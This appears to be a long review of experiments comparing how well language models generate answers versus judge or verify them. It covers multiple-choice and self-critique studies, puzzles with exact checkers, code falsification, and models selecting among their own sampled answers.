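In another of their experiments, the models did well on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but accuracy fell sharply when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Even the largest model chose it too rarely. A model can pick the best of four options just by ranking them, but to pick "none of the above" it has to judge whether any of the other options is good enough.

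### Comparing models with people

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, propose that models differ from people in how the two abilities go together. People can usually understand expert work long before they can produce it. Models learn by reproducing such work, so they might become good at producing it without a matching ability to understand it. If g is a score for generation and u a score for understanding, the hypothesis for a given task is

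g(human) = g(model) ⟹ u(human) − u(model) > ε

where ε is some reasonably large margin. In words, a person who produces answers as well as the model does should be clearly better at understanding them.

Because the hypothesis compares models with people, it can hold for a model that judges better than it generates. Suppose a model produces acceptable answers 90% of the time and picks the right option 92% of the time, while people score 85% and 98%. This fits the hypothesis because the model does better than people at generating answers and worse than people at judging them.

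West and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarisation, common sense and simple inference. For each dataset, the models wrote their own responses in one test and chose the correct response from a list in another. On 10 datasets, at least one model matched or beat people at writing responses but did worse than people at choosing them, and on 7 of those, both models did.

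The two scores use different standards. Crowd workers judged whether each written response was acceptable, but a multiple-choice answer counted as right only if it matched the dataset's answer. In one example, the question is why Austin goes to a bar after a rough day at work. GPT-4 could pass the written version with any sensible reason, but to pass a multiple-choice version, it would have to pick the dataset's answer, "Settle down". The workers also often preferred GPT-4's responses to human ones, partly for their length and elegant style, which may have made its mistakes easier to miss.

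The human scores for generating and choosing come from different groups of people. For the generation score, workers graded the dataset's reference responses, which other people had written earlier. The choosing score is based on the majority vote of three workers from a pool that the researchers had selected for careful work. If each worker were right 85% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. The models' choices were not combined in this way. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the two abilities are related in any one person, and it probably exaggerates how far models lag behind a single person at choosing.

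West and colleagues also asked models questions about text the models had just written. In the summarisation version, a model received a summary, wrote an article to fit it, and then had to pick the best summary of that article from several options. The researchers kept only articles that people had approved. The models often made mistakes, and people answered the same questions more accurately. The researchers assumed but did not test that people would do at least as well on questions about their own writing.

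A smaller set of examples is less persuasive. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" before one of them, Bob, sketches a house. When asked how many times Bob sketched the house, it replied that the story mentions one sketch. The researchers count this as an error, though a careful reader might give the same reply. The researchers also chose these examples because the model got them wrong, so they don't show how often it makes such mistakes.

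The result reversed when the writing task had precise rules, such as writing a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth. GPT-4 was often better at judging whether its text obeyed such rules than at obeying them. Writing the sentence requires making sense while putting certain words in fixed positions, whereas checking it only requires counting words.

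### How the wrong options change the result

West and colleagues varied the difficulty of the wrong options for two of the language datasets. One was XSUM, a collection of news articles with short summaries. An easy wrong option was the summary of a different article. To make a hard one, they replaced up to two names or other entities in the original article with others from the same article, then had GPT-4 summarise the altered version. This produced a fluent summary of the right story with a detail or two wrong. GPT-4 chose the correct summary 100% of the time against easy options and 19% of the time against hard ones, while people remained accurate on both.

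The subtle errors may not fully explain the fall to 19%. A person wrote the correct summary and GPT-4 wrote the hard wrong ones, so GPT-4 could have failed by choosing text in its own style. A test with GPT-4's paraphrase of the correct summary as the right option would separate the two explanations. The researchers made the hard options in the same way for the other dataset, which contains dialogues based on a document, but GPT-4 did much better on it.

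The effect on the gap is easiest to see in their image experiments. Midjourney, an image generator, drew pictures to match captions from four collections. OpenCLIP, a separate model that scores how well an image fits a caption, then chose between a correct picture and a wrong one. The wrong picture was either one drawn for a different caption (easy) or a failed attempt at the same caption (hard). The table gives the results for the largest OpenCLIP model.

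| Captions | Midjourney draws a correct picture | OpenCLIP chooses correctly, easy | OpenCLIP chooses correctly, hard | People choose correctly, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85% | 100% | 63% | 86% |
| PaintSkill | 80% | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| T2ICompBench | 71% | 100% | 69% | 94% |
| DrawBench | 63% | 100% | 69% | 100% |

Choosing scores higher than drawing on all four collections when the wrong pictures are easy to rule out, but lower on three of them when they are hard. West and colleagues report that drawing lagged behind choosing, but their overall choosing scores average the easy and hard results, so a different mix could have produced the opposite finding from the same pictures. The two tasks also aren't equally demanding, since guessing would score 50% at choosing and Midjourney had four attempts at each caption. One program draws and another chooses, so the table doesn't compare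 the two abilities within a single model.

The same reversal can happen within one model. Suppose a model names the right capital for 60 of 100 countries and is firmly mistaken about the other 40. It then has to choose, for each country, between the right capital and one wrong option.

- If the wrong option is always "Banana", the model chooses correctly for all 100 countries, and judging is 40 points ahead.
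- If the wrong option is the wrong answer the model finds most likely, it chooses correctly for the 60 countries it knows, and the gap is zero.
- If the experimenter searches for wrong options that mislead the model even about countries it knows, and finds them for 15 of the 60, the model chooses correctly for 45 countries. Judging is now 15 points behind.

An option could mislead a model that would have answered correctly unaided, because the option may include details the model is unsure of. A model can leave such details out of a summary it writes, but it has to check them when it judges somebody else's.

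The right set of options depends on what the judge is for, and none of these sets gives a single true size for the gap. Someone who wants to filter a model's own answers should test the judge on the mistakes that model actually makes, in the same proportions. A teacher who wants to mark homework should test it on the mistakes that students make.

### Whether the two forms agree

Other studies test whether a model's answers agree with its verdicts, regardless of which are more accurate. Li and colleagues, whose example of ChatGPT and 7+8 appeared earlier, built a benchmark to measure this consistency and proposed a way to improve it. According to the annotated reading list *Generator-Validator Gap*, a later paper, *RankAlign* by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), treats the problem as one of ranking.

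If a model gives an answer and then judges that answer wrong, one of the two replies must be mistaken, so inconsistency reveals an error without an answer key. But consistency doesn't show that either reply is right. A model that names London as the capital of France and then approves London is consistent. Training a model to agree with itself could therefore make it correct its answers or endorse its mistakes. To tell which happened, a researcher has to measure the model's accuracy on both forms before and after the training.

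Consistency is also hard to define when a question has many right answers, like the request for a French city in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*. Requiring the probability of generating an answer to equal the probability of approving it would penalise a model for behaving correctly. Comparing rankings avoids this requirement, but even the rankings need not match completely. It is fine for a model to generate Paris more readily than Lille while approving both equally, as long as both forms rank every French city above London.

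### Tests in which judging comes out worse

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, tests the assumption that verifying a solution should be easier than solving the task. Across several benchmarks and model families, models were often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks, which included multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems.

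This is surprising for questions with a single right answer, because a model could check a proposed answer by solving the question itself and comparing the two. A model that solves 90% of the questions would accept 90% of correct answers this way. It would also reject at least 90% of wrong ones, since it would accept a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. If such a model verifies with less than 90% balanced accuracy, either it isn't using this method or seeing the proposed answer has made it worse at solving the questions.

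The paper reports that the models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected incorrect ones. They often missed a small, local error in an otherwise correct solution, and they judged more accurately when the prompt gave explicit criteria. A judge that accepts 95% of correct solutions and rejects only 30% of incorrect ones is still useful for filtering, because its balanced accuracy is 62.5%, above the 50% expected from chance.

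Models do not always lean toward accepting answers, however. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, had openly available models check solutions to linear equations, including valid solutions written in an unusual way. The models judged conventional solutions accurately but wrongly rejected the unusual valid ones at rates that reached 75.6–85.3%. So the choice of correct answers can change a judge's score as much as the choice of wrong ones. Models may be judging partly by how closely a solution resembles the standard one, which would also explain why they miss a small error in a solution that otherwise looks normal.

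Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, ran a larger test on nine reasoning models, which are models trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. They wanted to prevent the models from judging a solution merely by solving the problem and comparing answers. They therefore took mathematics problems with correct solutions and spoiled the reasoning while keeping the final answer. They did this in four ways:

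- removing a fact from the question that the solution relies on,
- shuffling the steps,
- deleting an essential step,
- replacing the solution with a circular argument.

The models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They accepted at least 90.5% of sound solutions and rejected at least 97.4% of solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. On solutions with flawed reasoning but correct answers, accuracy ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, even though the prompts explained these flaws and included six graded examples.

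Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 people, each of whom solved three school-level problems and graded nine solutions. Unlike in West and colleagues' study, the same people did both tasks. They solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly graded 74.5% of the spoiled solutions, a difference of about 6 points. They took less time to grade a solution than to solve a problem, whereas the models wrote more when grading spoiled solutions than when solving problems.

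The models seem to have treated a correct answer as evidence of correct reasoning. In many of their chains of thought, they solved the problem first and then overlooked or excused the flaws in the solution. The researchers also added one to the final answers of spoiled solutions that four openly available models had wrongly accepted, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of these solutions, depending on the model.

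It is less clear that the models are worse at judging solutions than at producing them. Sun and colleagues scored the models' own solutions only by the final answer, so a model could skip an essential step and still get full credit. When grading, the models had to find faults in the reasoning, which is a stricter standard. Solutions that were wrong throughout give a fairer test of how well the models judge answers, and the models did at least as well at grading these as they did at solving problems. But these solutions may have been easy to reject, because another model had written them to be wrong and they concerned problems that the judges could nearly always solve.

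Some of the flaws are also open to dispute. People scored close to chance on solutions with a deleted step, perhaps because many of them filled in the step themselves and saw nothing wrong. In one circular solution, a student has to find the number of trucks in a collection of 60 vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks. The student cites a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that the answer is 20. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra gave full marks, crediting the student with a valid equation. The student never wrote the equation, but a lenient teacher might also have given full marks, because the student did say that 20 is the number that, added to its double, makes 60.

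### Problems a model has never solved

If a model can recognise good reasoning that it can't produce, it could in principle train itself by rewarding its rare good attempts. *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* (2026) tests this idea on problems the model never solves, where it would be most valuable. The paper calls the idea the "generative AI paradox" of West and colleagues, although their hypothesis is the reverse, that models generate better than they understand.

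The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba. The researchers took 51 problems from the 2018–2023 AIME papers that the model had failed to solve in all of 1,024 attempts. The AIME is an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would be expected to hit the right answer at least once on about 33 of the 51. The model must have kept repeating the same wrong answers or often failed to reach an answer at all.

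The researchers pre-registered the test, fixing its design and success criteria before running it. The test had four conditions, and the model met none of the criteria. Following their own rule, the researchers cancelled a planned experiment on a larger model.

The researchers then looked for the same failure in 17 further measurements on models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, including some with later training. In each case they showed the model a valid or a corrupted chain of reasoning and measured the probability it gave to a fixed final answer. The probabilities were almost the same for both chains, and they concluded that models of this kind share a general limit on recognising valid reasoning.

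A reviewer noticed that the corrupted chains still contained the original final answer. A model could give that answer a high probability by copying it, whether or not it had noticed the corruption, so the measurement could not detect an ability to recognise bad reasoning. Sun and colleagues also left the answer in place, but they asked models to grade the whole solution, so a model that noticed the flaw could show this in its grade.

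The researchers ran four new checks, which partly refuted their broader conclusion. These included changing the answer in the corrupted chains, asking for a yes-or-no verdict, and measuring the probability the model assigned to each token. Models were sensitive to the content of the reasoning at every size the researchers confirmed. The verdicts of models with instruction training separated valid from corrupted reasoning five times as well as those of models without it. Token probabilities also reacted at the point of corruption on every problem.

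A model's reaction to a corrupted token is limited evidence that it can follow the proof, since a misplaced number can be improbable simply because it doesn't fit the text around it. The small model still failed the original test on these 51 problems, but that result may not generalize to more capable models, and the test could have hidden some of the small model's ability. A 2024 paper by Hu and Frank, from the reading list mentioned earlier, found that the extra demands of a test can hide what smaller models can do. A base model that has never learned to answer questions about a proof might do badly on such questions even if its probabilities distinguish good steps from bad ones.

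## Experiments that vary the type of task

If checking an answer is easier than producing one for only some kinds of problem, a model that judges its own answers should do better on those problems but not on others. Several experiments have tested this by giving the same model different types of task.

### Trivia and small sudokus

Song and colleagues compared two tasks for which theory predicts opposite results. The first used 3,610 trivia questions from Natural Questions, where confirming an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. The second used 288 sudoku puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid, whose solutions are quick to check. Alibaba's Qwen-2 base models, in four sizes, answered the questions and then filtered their own answers.

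| Model size (parameters) | Trivia: correct before filtering | Trivia: gain in points | Sudoku: correct before filtering | Sudoku: gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6.5% | −0.1 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The table shows the trivia gains under one of two filtering rules, and the gains under the other were even closer to zero. Song and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a model that didn't learn a fact in training can neither name the answer nor check a guess. Davidson and colleagues later found a gap for facts, but only within a certain range of exposure to them in training.

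More surprisingly, filtering sudoku answers nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy but didn't help the other three, even though checking a grid is simple. On GSM8k, the set of school arithmetic problems, the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter models did gain 2 or 3 points from scoring their own answers, about as much as the largest model.

Song and colleagues suggest that a model has to learn how to check. A few lines of code can check a sudoku, but a language model has to reason through the grid, even when the prompt explains what to look for. Most models' training text probably includes examples of people checking mathematics, but rarely of people checking sudokus. A small model could imitate a familiar kind of arithmetic check, but would have to work out the sudoku check for itself. Song and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results. One could test it by training a small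 model on sudoku solutions marked right or wrong and seeing whether it begins to gain from checking.

The smaller models' low accuracy may also be part of the reason. A judge that accepts 90% of correct grids and rejects 90% of wrong ones would raise the 7 billion parameter model's accuracy from 2.1% to about 16%, if the model's correct grids were spread evenly over the puzzles. But if the model always solved the same few puzzles and never solved the others, no judge could raise its accuracy.

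The comparison between sudoku and trivia is also imperfect, because the method of judging differed between them. On sudoku, the models reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. The trivia figures use only the probability of the word "Correct", a method that gave no gain on school arithmetic even for some medium-sized models.

### Puzzles with an exact checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubt that the formal difficulty of a problem matters to a language model at all. If a model mostly retrieves things resembling its training text, they argue, it has no reason to find checking easier just because a program would. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds, all of which a simple program can check exactly:

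- Game of 24: combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- Graph colouring: colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour, using a limited number of colours.
- Blocksworld: list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another.
- Mystery Blocksworld: solve the same kind of problem with the actions and properties renamed, so that a move might be called "succumb".

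In each round, GPT-4 proposed a solution. In a separate prompt, the researchers gave GPT-4 the problem and the solution and asked whether the solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong. If GPT-4 judged it correct, the loop ended. Otherwise, the next prompt listed all the earlier proposals with their criticisms and requested another attempt, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4 as critic with an exact checker and varied how much feedback it gave. In the most extreme version, the checker gave no feedback, and GPT-4 received the original question again until the checker accepted an answer.

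| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 as critic | GPT-4 as critic, with written reasoning | Exact checker, names the first error | Exact checker, replies only "wrong" | Exact checker, no feedback, 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 32% | 38% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 0% | 37% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 53% | 87% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 5% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

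With GPT-4 as critic and no written reasoning, accuracy fell on three of the four tasks. The drops on Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld could be due to chance, but the drop on graph colouring is too large to be. With an exact checker, accuracy rose on every task. Majority voting over 15 answers barely changed accuracy, so GPT-4 was producing correct answers, but it could not recognise them and did not produce them often enough for them to win the vote.

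The researchers conclude that most of the benefit comes from making many guesses and checking them reliably, and that the content of the criticism matters little. The graph colouring results support this, since GPT-4 did slightly better with no feedback than with any kind of feedback. On Game of 24, 25 tries without feedback gave a score of 42%, higher than 15 rounds with feedback. The conclusion does not account for Blocksworld, where naming the first error gave 87% and a bare "wrong" gave 60%, a difference far too large to be chance on 100 problems.

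GPT-4's failures as a critic differed between tasks. In a separate test on a mixture of solutions, most of which the researchers had constructed, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. It typically picked two points of the same colour and falsely claimed that they were connected. In the loop, such a critic rejects correct answers until the loop ends, so the final answer is a later, often worse one.

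The comparison between the two versions of Blocksworld is the best evidence here for Song and colleagues' hypothesis. The rules for checking a plan are the same in both, but GPT-4 accepted 85% of correct plans in the ordinary version and only 3% in the renamed one, where it rejected nearly every plan. Its balanced accuracy fell from 83% to 51%, which is about chance. Formal difficulty can't explain the drop, since only the words changed. However, the odd words may have been misleading to GPT-4 as well as unfamiliar.

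On Game of 24, part of the problem was that GPT-4 had to judge expressions without writing out any working. Given 1, 1, 4 and 6, which make 24 when simply multiplied together, it proposed 6 / (1 / 4), which equals 24 but leaves out one of the 1s. GPT-4 correctly judged 87% of the expressions in the mixed set, but only 71% of those it had written itself. At its usual success rate of 5%, nearly all of its own expressions would have been wrong, so it must have accepted roughly three in ten of the wrong ones. A loop that stops at the first approval would then usually stop at a wrong answer within a few rounds.

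When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first, GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set rose to 99%, and the loop solved 32% of the problems instead of 3%. The researchers report this in an appendix and stress that it is still below the exact checker's 38%. But it shows that a model could improve greatly by criticising itself on a task with a short, familiar check, if it could write out the arithmetic. On graph colouring, GPT-4 still rejected 60% of correct colourings after the same change.

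### Telling that an answer is bad and saying why

A judge can also fail in a way that a bare verdict would hide, by correctly rating an answer as bad without being able to point out the flaw. This matters most when a person has to act on the criticism. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to answer questions, to predict whether an answer contains flaws, and to write criticisms. They then measured all three abilities on one scale:

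- The generator score (G) is the average quality of a single sampled answer.
- The discriminator score (D) is the average quality after sampling two answers and keeping the one that the model rates as less likely to be flawed.
- The critique score (C) is the average quality after sampling two answers, having the model criticise each, and keeping the one with the less serious valid criticism. A person or a program decides which criticisms are valid.

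Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, so G is 50%. A perfect discriminator would pick a correct answer whenever at least one of the two answers was correct, which gives a D of 75%. If the model can state a valid flaw in only half of its wrong answers, and the choice is random when it can't, C is 62.5%. The 12.5-point difference between D and C measures what the model can detect but doesn't state. Because both scores come from choosing between answers to the same question, a model can't raise them by recognising which questions are hard.

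The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, with people as judges. A program could judge the four other tasks, which were adding two six-digit numbers, finding variable values that make a logical formula true, putting words in alphabetical order, and answering pairs of reading-comprehension questions from the RACE dataset. A criticism had to name a specific error, such as a wrong digit and its correct value, a false part of the formula, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order.

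D and C were higher than G except where the models couldn't do the task at all. These models had seen many examples of flawed answers and criticisms, so models without that training might not gain in the same way. For the tasks with program judges, the training included 100,000 examples of judging answers and 50,000 of criticising them.

On summaries and logical formulas, D was higher than C. The difference on summaries stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability, because larger models became better both at writing helpful criticisms and at rating answers. Saunders and colleagues take this to mean that even the large models had relevant knowledge that they did not express. If so, a person relying on a model's criticisms would miss problems that the model's own score reflects.

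But a model can have a higher D without knowing of a particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might judge a summary to be poor, with no flaw to report, because it recognises the writing style of one of the people who wrote the training examples and has learned that this person's summaries tend to be poor.

C was higher than D on addition and the reading questions. One reason may be that the program discards invalid criticisms, so a model is not penalized for wrongly guessing at an error. The discriminator's verdicts are not filtered this way. C therefore includes some outside information, and a higher C than D does not prove that a model checks its own answers better when it explains its verdict.

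### Newer models on plans, puzzles, mathematics and code

These results are now mostly of historical interest as measures of what models can do. GPT-4 and Qwen-2 came before the reasoning models, and OpenAI's critic models are older still. Some of the findings have changed with newer models or better prompts.

Planning is the clearest case. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny et al., 2025) had models from October 2024 propose and criticize Blocksworld plans in a similar loop. The prompt stated when each move is allowed and what it changes, and told the model to go through the plan move by move, tracking the position of the blocks. The score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, and that of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68% to 89.5%. When Gemini voted five times on each plan, its score came close to the one it reached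 with an exact checker.

This result would be expected if models need to learn how to check, since the prompt taught the procedure. The comparison with GPT-4's rise from 40% to 55% isn't controlled, because the models and the number of solved examples in the prompt also differed. Some of the Blocksworld prompts also included a little outside information, in the form of eight sample criticisms whose verdicts the researchers had matched against an exact checker. Even with the procedure, Google's smaller Gemma-2 27B gained nothing on Blocksworld and only a little on a delivery-planning task.

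Lu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of tasks, testing 37 models on nine of them. Judging gave larger gains on sudoku, satisfiability and mathematics problems than on multiplying matrices or answering questions about common sense, science and social science. This matches the theory fairly well, since the product of two matrices has no short check like the one for a sudoku. When models judged their own answers, however, the gains were small on every task, and even these may be overstated because Lu and colleagues pool answers to different questions.

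The two families of reasoning models that Lu and colleagues tested, Qwen3 and versions of DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from judging themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families. These phrases don't prove that a useful check took place. But if this explanation is right, checking could be easy and valuable for a reasoning model even when the measured gain is near zero, because the model has already caught the errors it can catch by the time it judges its answer.

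Models that can check their own reasoning still solve more logic puzzles when a program checks their work over many turns. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds, whose rules a program can check after every move. In a single attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 20.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 0.3%. When the models could work over many turns with the program checking the board, they solved 56.0% and 30.0%. The rules are simple enough that a model could in principle do the same checks in its chain of thought. But the difference doesn't measure only how badly models do these checks, because working over many turns also gave them far more time, with a median of 29 turns per attempt.

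*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three frontier models check each step of their own solutions to hard, open-ended math problems, and compared their verdicts with labels from human experts. Each model's share of correct verdicts was higher than its share of correct steps, which the paper takes as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But this is a low bar, because a judge that approves every step gets as many verdicts right as there are correct steps. A model beats that score if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones, which random guessing will usually do when most of the steps are wrong.

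Code provides the strongest evidence that models can be better at generating correct answers than at recognizing wrong ones. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected 324 incorrect programs that people had submitted to programming competitions. For each program, a model had to find a valid input on which it gives the wrong output. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, found one for at most 8.9% of the programs without a correct program in the prompt, and for 9.3% with one. Letting it run code did not help. Sinha and colleagues estimate from o3-mini's competition rating that it could solve 48.7% of the same problems from scratch.

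One failing input is enough to prove a program wrong, but the model has to find it among a huge number of inputs on which the program works. The researchers made the task harder than ordinary judging by favouring programs that had passed all of the competition's official tests before another contestant found an input on which they failed. They also removed any programs that failed on random inputs. A model might correctly call a program wrong without being able to construct an input that proves it. And since people wrote the programs, the result doesn't show how well o3-mini would catch its own bugs.

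### Which properties of a task matter

The table lists the strongest measurements on each side for five task properties. Most tasks have more than one of these properties. In Blocksworld, for example, the check is short and can be taught in a prompt.

| Property of the task | Best case for easier self-checking | Best case against |
|---|---|---|
| Short certificate: one quick pass over the solution settles whether it is right | The largest Qwen-2 model rose from 9% to 26% on small sudokus by filtering its own answers (Song and colleagues) | GPT-4 fell from 16% to 2% on graph colouring as its own critic (Stechly and colleagues) |
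| Local errors: a single wrong step or line is enough to reject the solution | Three frontier models judged steps in their own mathematics more often correctly than they produced correct steps (*Hard2Verify*) | o3-mini could break fewer than 10% of subtly wrong programs, though other people wrote them (Sinha and colleagues) |
| Familiar checking procedure: training or the prompt has shown the model how to check | Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 50% to 89% on Blocksworld with a prompt that explained the check (Bohnet and colleagues) | Gemma-2 27B gained nothing on Blocksworld with the same method (Bohnet and colleagues) |
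| Pure recall: the answer is a fact that needs no working out | Controlled experiments with made-up facts found a robust gap, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training (Davidson and colleagues) | Qwen-2 models of every size gained less than 1 point on trivia by filtering their own answers (Song and colleagues) |
| Matters of taste: quality depends on people's opinions | Choosing between two of its own summaries gave a trained model better ones on average, by people's ratings (Saunders and colleagues) | The ratings themselves are unreliable: people found flaws in 54% of a model's summaries unaided and in 78% with its criticisms to hand (Saunders and colleagues) |

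## Experiments in which a model picks among its own answers

If a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones, it should choose well among several. To test this, an experimenter samples k answers to each question from the model, has it pick one, and checks whether that answer is right. The wrong options are the model's own mistakes, so the experimenter doesn't have to invent them. A user can also apply the procedure directly, though it takes extra computation.

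A model that picked at random would score, on average, its pass rate, or single-sample accuracy. A model that always found a correct answer when there was one would score pass@k. The distance between these two scores is the headroom, and the share of it that the model recovers is

(accuracy of chosen answers − single-sample accuracy) / (pass@k − single-sample accuracy)

Suppose a model's single answers are correct on 40% of questions, and at least one of eight sampled answers is correct on 80%. If the model picks a correct answer from the eight on 50% of all questions, selection raises its accuracy by 10 percentage points out of a possible 40, or 25% of the possible gain.

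The measure depends on k and on how easy the answers are to guess. A puzzle that asks for three yes-or-no answers has only eight possible replies, so 200 blind guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Part of the headroom is then lucky guesses with worthless reasoning, which a judge has little reason to prefer. Comparisons are safest between experiments that use the same k and the same questions.

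Beating random choice is also weak evidence that a model can recognise its correct answers. A model that sees its answers side by side could do it just by picking the most common one, which is what majority voting does without any judging. Beating a majority vote over the same samples is better evidence.

### Ways of choosing

Song and colleagues compared three of the ways of judging answers described in the opening section: the probability of the word "Correct", a written justification with a mark from 1 to 10, and a knockout tournament. The first two select the answer with the highest score, and the tournament selects the winner of the final.

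The probability takes little compute, since the model writes no reasoning, but it was unreliable on school arithmetic. Written reasoning raised the accuracy of every medium-sized and large model. However, the most common mark was 10 for every model whose marks Song and colleagues examined, so marks often don't distinguish between the best answers.

A tournament avoids ties by making the judge choose one answer from every pair. The gain usually shrank from round to round, because the wrong answers that survive early rounds are the ones the judge tends to mistake for correct. Models slightly favored the answer shown first, choosing it 56% of the time on average. Song and colleagues also found that keeping only answers that passed several methods usually worked better than using one method, since the methods make partly different mistakes.

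### Correct answers that models pass over

*The Self-Verification Cliff*, a 2026 workshop paper by Jain, measured the recovered headroom on 86 problems from the AIME, a math competition with whole-number answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini produced eight samples per problem, and at least one was correct on 47 problems (54.7%). The model picked a correct answer on 36 problems (41.9%) and a wrong one on the other 11 of those 47.

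Jain calculates that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of its headroom. This implies a single-sample accuracy of about 35%. Random choice would therefore have been right on about 30 problems, and the model's own choices were right on about 6 more, out of a possible 17. Google's Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. Majority voting did not solve the selection problem either, which Jain attributes to the diversity of the answers to these problems.

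Jain also tried other models as the judge. A stronger model from a different family did 3.5 percentage points better than self-selection, and a weaker one did 2.3 points worse. On 86 problems, these are differences of three and two problems, so either could easily be chance.

The paper's title says that the gap widens with capability, based on the better of the two generators leaving more points unrecovered. However, two models can't establish a trend, and a model can leave more points unrecovered even if it judges better. A model that recovers 40% of a 30-point headroom misses 18 points, while one that recovers 30% of a 20-point headroom misses 14. The experiment also covers only competition mathematics, where answers can be graded exactly, so it doesn't show how the same models would choose among answers to other kinds of question.

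### Better judges, subtler mistakes

Larger experiments give firmer evidence about the effect of the judge's strength. Song and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen-2 base models judge one another's answers to GSM8K's school arithmetic problems. The table shows the gain in percentage points from filtering answers by the judge's written marks.

| Model that wrote the answers | 0.5 billion judges | 1.5 billion judges | 7 billion judges | 72 billion judges |
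|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7 billion | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72 billion | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

A larger judge improves any model's answers more, but a given judge usually adds less when a larger model wrote the answers. The largest model raised the smallest model's accuracy by 21.6 points and its own by 2.3. When models judged their own answers, the gain did not grow steadily with size beyond the smallest model. The pattern was less regular for Meta's Llama-2 models, where the largest judge improved the middle-sized model's answers slightly more than the smallest model's.

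Gains also shrink as generators get stronger, because fewer errors are left to remove. Song and colleagues therefore measured the relative gain as well. With written marks, it rose steadily with the computing used in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. They conjecture that the relative gain grows in proportion to the logarithm of that computing, at a different rate for each model family. Some small models, including the smallest Qwen-2 and the 7 billion parameter Llama-2, gained nothing from almost any method of judging their own answers.

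The table can't show whether stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot or only rarer. Zhou and colleagues tested this by measuring how often judges reject wrong answers. They had 14 openly available models and OpenAI's GPT-4o judge answers from all 15 models on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. To compare the models' errors fairly, they used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, and took one wrong answer from each model per problem. Judges still missed more of the stronger models' errors.

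Their example cases suggest that this happens because a strong model may overlook one possibility early on and then reason correctly from the incomplete list, producing an orderly solution with a wrong result. Weak models more often contradict themselves, and a judge can notice the contradictions.

Judges accept correct answers more readily on easy problems, but their rejection of wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results. On a hard problem, the judge's own answer is more often wrong, so the judge rejects correct answers that differ from it. A model choosing among its own samples would be prone to this mistake on the problems where its correct answers are rare and a good choice would help most.

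A judge's own skill at solving problems mattered most at medium difficulty. On problems that the models solved 40–50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's solving ability. On mathematics problems that the models solved 10–30% of the time, accuracy levelled off around 65%, even for much better solvers. On the hardest natural-language reasoning problems, accuracy was below chance. Judges with similarly high solving scores differed widely in how well they judged answers to easy problems.

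With GPT-4o as the judge, filtering helped weak and middling generators the most. On moderately easy mathematics problems, it narrowed Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. When the strong Qwen2.5-72B generated the answers, filtering added at most about 10 points at any level of difficulty, and replacing GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the judge made little difference.

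When a model judges its own answers, greater ability makes it a better judge but also makes the mistakes it has to catch subtler. This may be why the Qwen-2 models gained so little from judging their own answers as they got larger, although the largest was excellent at judging the smallest model's answers.

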